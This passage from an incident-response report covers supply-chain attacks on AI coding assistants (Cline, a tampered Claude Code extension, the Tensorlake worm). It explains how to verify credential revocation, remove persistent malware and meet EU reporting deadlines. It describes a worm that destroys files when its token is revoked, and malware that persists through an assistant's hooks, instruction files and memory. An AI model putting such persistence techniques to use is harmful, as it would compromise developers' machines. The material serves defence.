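The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm and Open VSX accounts, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users didn't need to act. It had also audited its earlier releases and found that authorised Cline accounts had published every npm version. That finding was weak evidence, because someone with a stolen token would also publish under Cline's name, as somebody did six days later.

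After the attack, Cline told Khan that the warning had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully. The anonymous email was probably accurate too, at least about npm.

Cline's staff looked at a list of credentials to check that the credential was gone. A better check is to send the registry a harmless request with the old token, such as a query for the account it belongs to. If the request succeeds, the token still works. This test takes a few seconds, and Cline had eight days to run it. Cline now requires its staff to test a revoked credential or match its fingerprint, and no longer accepts a management page as proof.

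The test does not show whether a thief used the old token to create new ones or to add an account, so the owner should also review everything the old token did while it was active.

### Recovering in the right order

Once somebody confirms that an update is harmful, the recovery has five steps:

1. Stop distributing the update.
2. Isolate the machines that installed it.
3. Remove what it left behind.
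4. Replace the credentials it could have reached, and test that the old ones no longer work.
5. Restore a known good version.

The publisher has to withdraw the bad version to stop its distribution, and also shut out whoever uploaded it, who could otherwise upload another. The agent-framework attacker published a second malicious version 33 minutes after the first. Withdrawing a version doesn't always remove it. Cline deprecated version 2.3.0 on npm, but deprecation only shows a warning and doesn't delete the file. Users should meanwhile turn off automatic updates, and companies should block the version in any private copy of the registry they keep. Cursor took its whole extension marketplace offline until it had checked the other extensions, which was inconvenient but reasonable because an attacker had been able to write to the marketplace's cache.

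Victims of credential theft usually revoke the stolen credentials at once, but with the Tensorlake worm this could have destroyed their files. The worm left a background program that kept checking with GitHub whether the stolen token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the program would run further code from the attacker. The Hacker News describes this code as likely destructive, while Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, says it would delete the user's entire home folder on both Linux and Windows. The more cautious wording may be better supported, but either account is a reason to stop the program before revoking the token.

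Cross therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network, stopping the background program and only then replacing the tokens. Neither account explains what the program does when it can't reach GitHub, and the program might treat a lost connection as a revoked token. The safest options are to stop the program immediately after disconnecting, or to switch the machine off and work from a copy of its disk.

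Delaying revocation is also risky, since the thief in the Nx case started using a stolen token within 74 seconds. Disconnecting a laptop within reach takes less than a minute, so by default it makes sense to do that before revoking the token. The choice is harder if the infected machine belongs to a colleague who is on a plane. If the machine has a recent backup stored elsewhere, it is probably better to revoke the token while the machine is still connected, because the colleague can recover the files and a working token lets the worm infect packages that other people install.

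Attackers will probably use similar tricks again. The malware in the May attack on TanStack also created a background program that used the stolen token, according to the security company Akamai.

#### Removing what the update left behind

Installing a clean version replaces the bad version's files but leaves anything that version added elsewhere. Neither updating nor uninstalling the tampered Claude Code extension removed the attacker's login key or the background scripts, which tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute.

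Cursor's *Security notice* gives users a short command that looks for the key, and longer scripts that delete the extension, the key and the background programs. The longer scripts also check that the removal worked, much as Cline should have checked the revocation, and report an error if anything remains. The short command is less reliable, because a user who had already deleted the key by hand would see a message that the machine was "not impacted" even though the attacker's scripts were still running.

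Early instructions can also be incomplete. The notice at first named only version 2.1.313. By 1 November it also named 2.1.312, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026). A company that had searched its machines on the first day needed to search again.

Recovery was easier for Cline's users, who had to update Cline and uninstall OpenClaw separately. Likhith warned that OpenClaw installs a permanent background service, while Plate said that this installation neither set up nor started one. Checking for the service takes little time, so users could do it whichever account was right.

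After an attack on an AI assistant, people should also check its hooks, instruction files and stored memory. If a developer cleaned the Tensorlake worm off a laptop and then downloaded the team's shared copy of an infected project, opening that project in Claude Code would start the malware again. The team therefore has to clean the shared projects before anyone reconnects.

Removing items one by one makes sense when investigators know everything the update did, as they did with Cline. The Tensorlake worm could run whatever code the attacker sent later, so it could leave different things on each victim's machine, and no published list would be complete. Erasing the machine and reinstalling everything is safer in that case. Cursor told its users to assess whether to rebuild each affected machine.

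#### Replacing credentials and restoring a good version

People should create new credentials on a machine that never had the bad update, because malware on the old one could steal those too. Cursor gave this advice even though the tampered extension sent only the names of environment variables, not the passwords in them. An attacker who logged in through the backdoor could have read the passwords later.

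When there are hundreds of credentials to replace, the order matters here too. Cursor first replaced the exposed credentials that carried the highest risk, then every credential in its internal systems. It also asked the services that had issued its customers' exposed credentials to cancel them, which protects customers who don't read their email. Where possible, it now restricts credentials to their intended location, so a thief who copies one to another computer can't use it.

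The last step is to install a known good version. For Tensorlake, Cross names 0.5.143, the version before the attack, and 0.5.145, the one after it. A user who pins versions can easily go back to the older one, but an updater that protects against rollback attacks would block it. Publishers should therefore release the clean code again under a higher number, as Cline did with 2.4.0.

A waiting period can also delay the repaired version because it is new, so the company should exempt that one version. It should also remove the bad version from its pin lists and lockfiles. Otherwise, the next colleague who sets up a laptop may install it from the lockfile, and the hash check won't catch it because the hash will match.

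### The duty to report in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report serious security problems to the authorities. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the duty covers flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty applies to products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

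The time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform that ENISA launched in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform sends the report to ENISA and to the national response teams in the countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the authorities can delay passing the information on.

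A harmful official update to a commercial assistant would probably count as a severe incident, because ENISA's examples include damage to a product's authenticity or integrity. Open-source *stewards*, organisations that support the development of free software used in commercial products, must report to the extent that they are involved in that development. A volunteer who publishes a small package as a hobby probably doesn't have to report, even if an assistant with millions of users depends on the package.

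The 24-hour limit is too long to stop most attacks of this kind, since the bad versions of Cline, Nx Console and agent-framework were all gone sooner. Early reports could still help other companies search their machines and check whether the same stolen credentials had given attackers access to their own products. The law might not have forced Cline to act on Khan's first message, because in January nobody had shown that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The anonymous email of 10 February, from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, would have been much harder to ignore.
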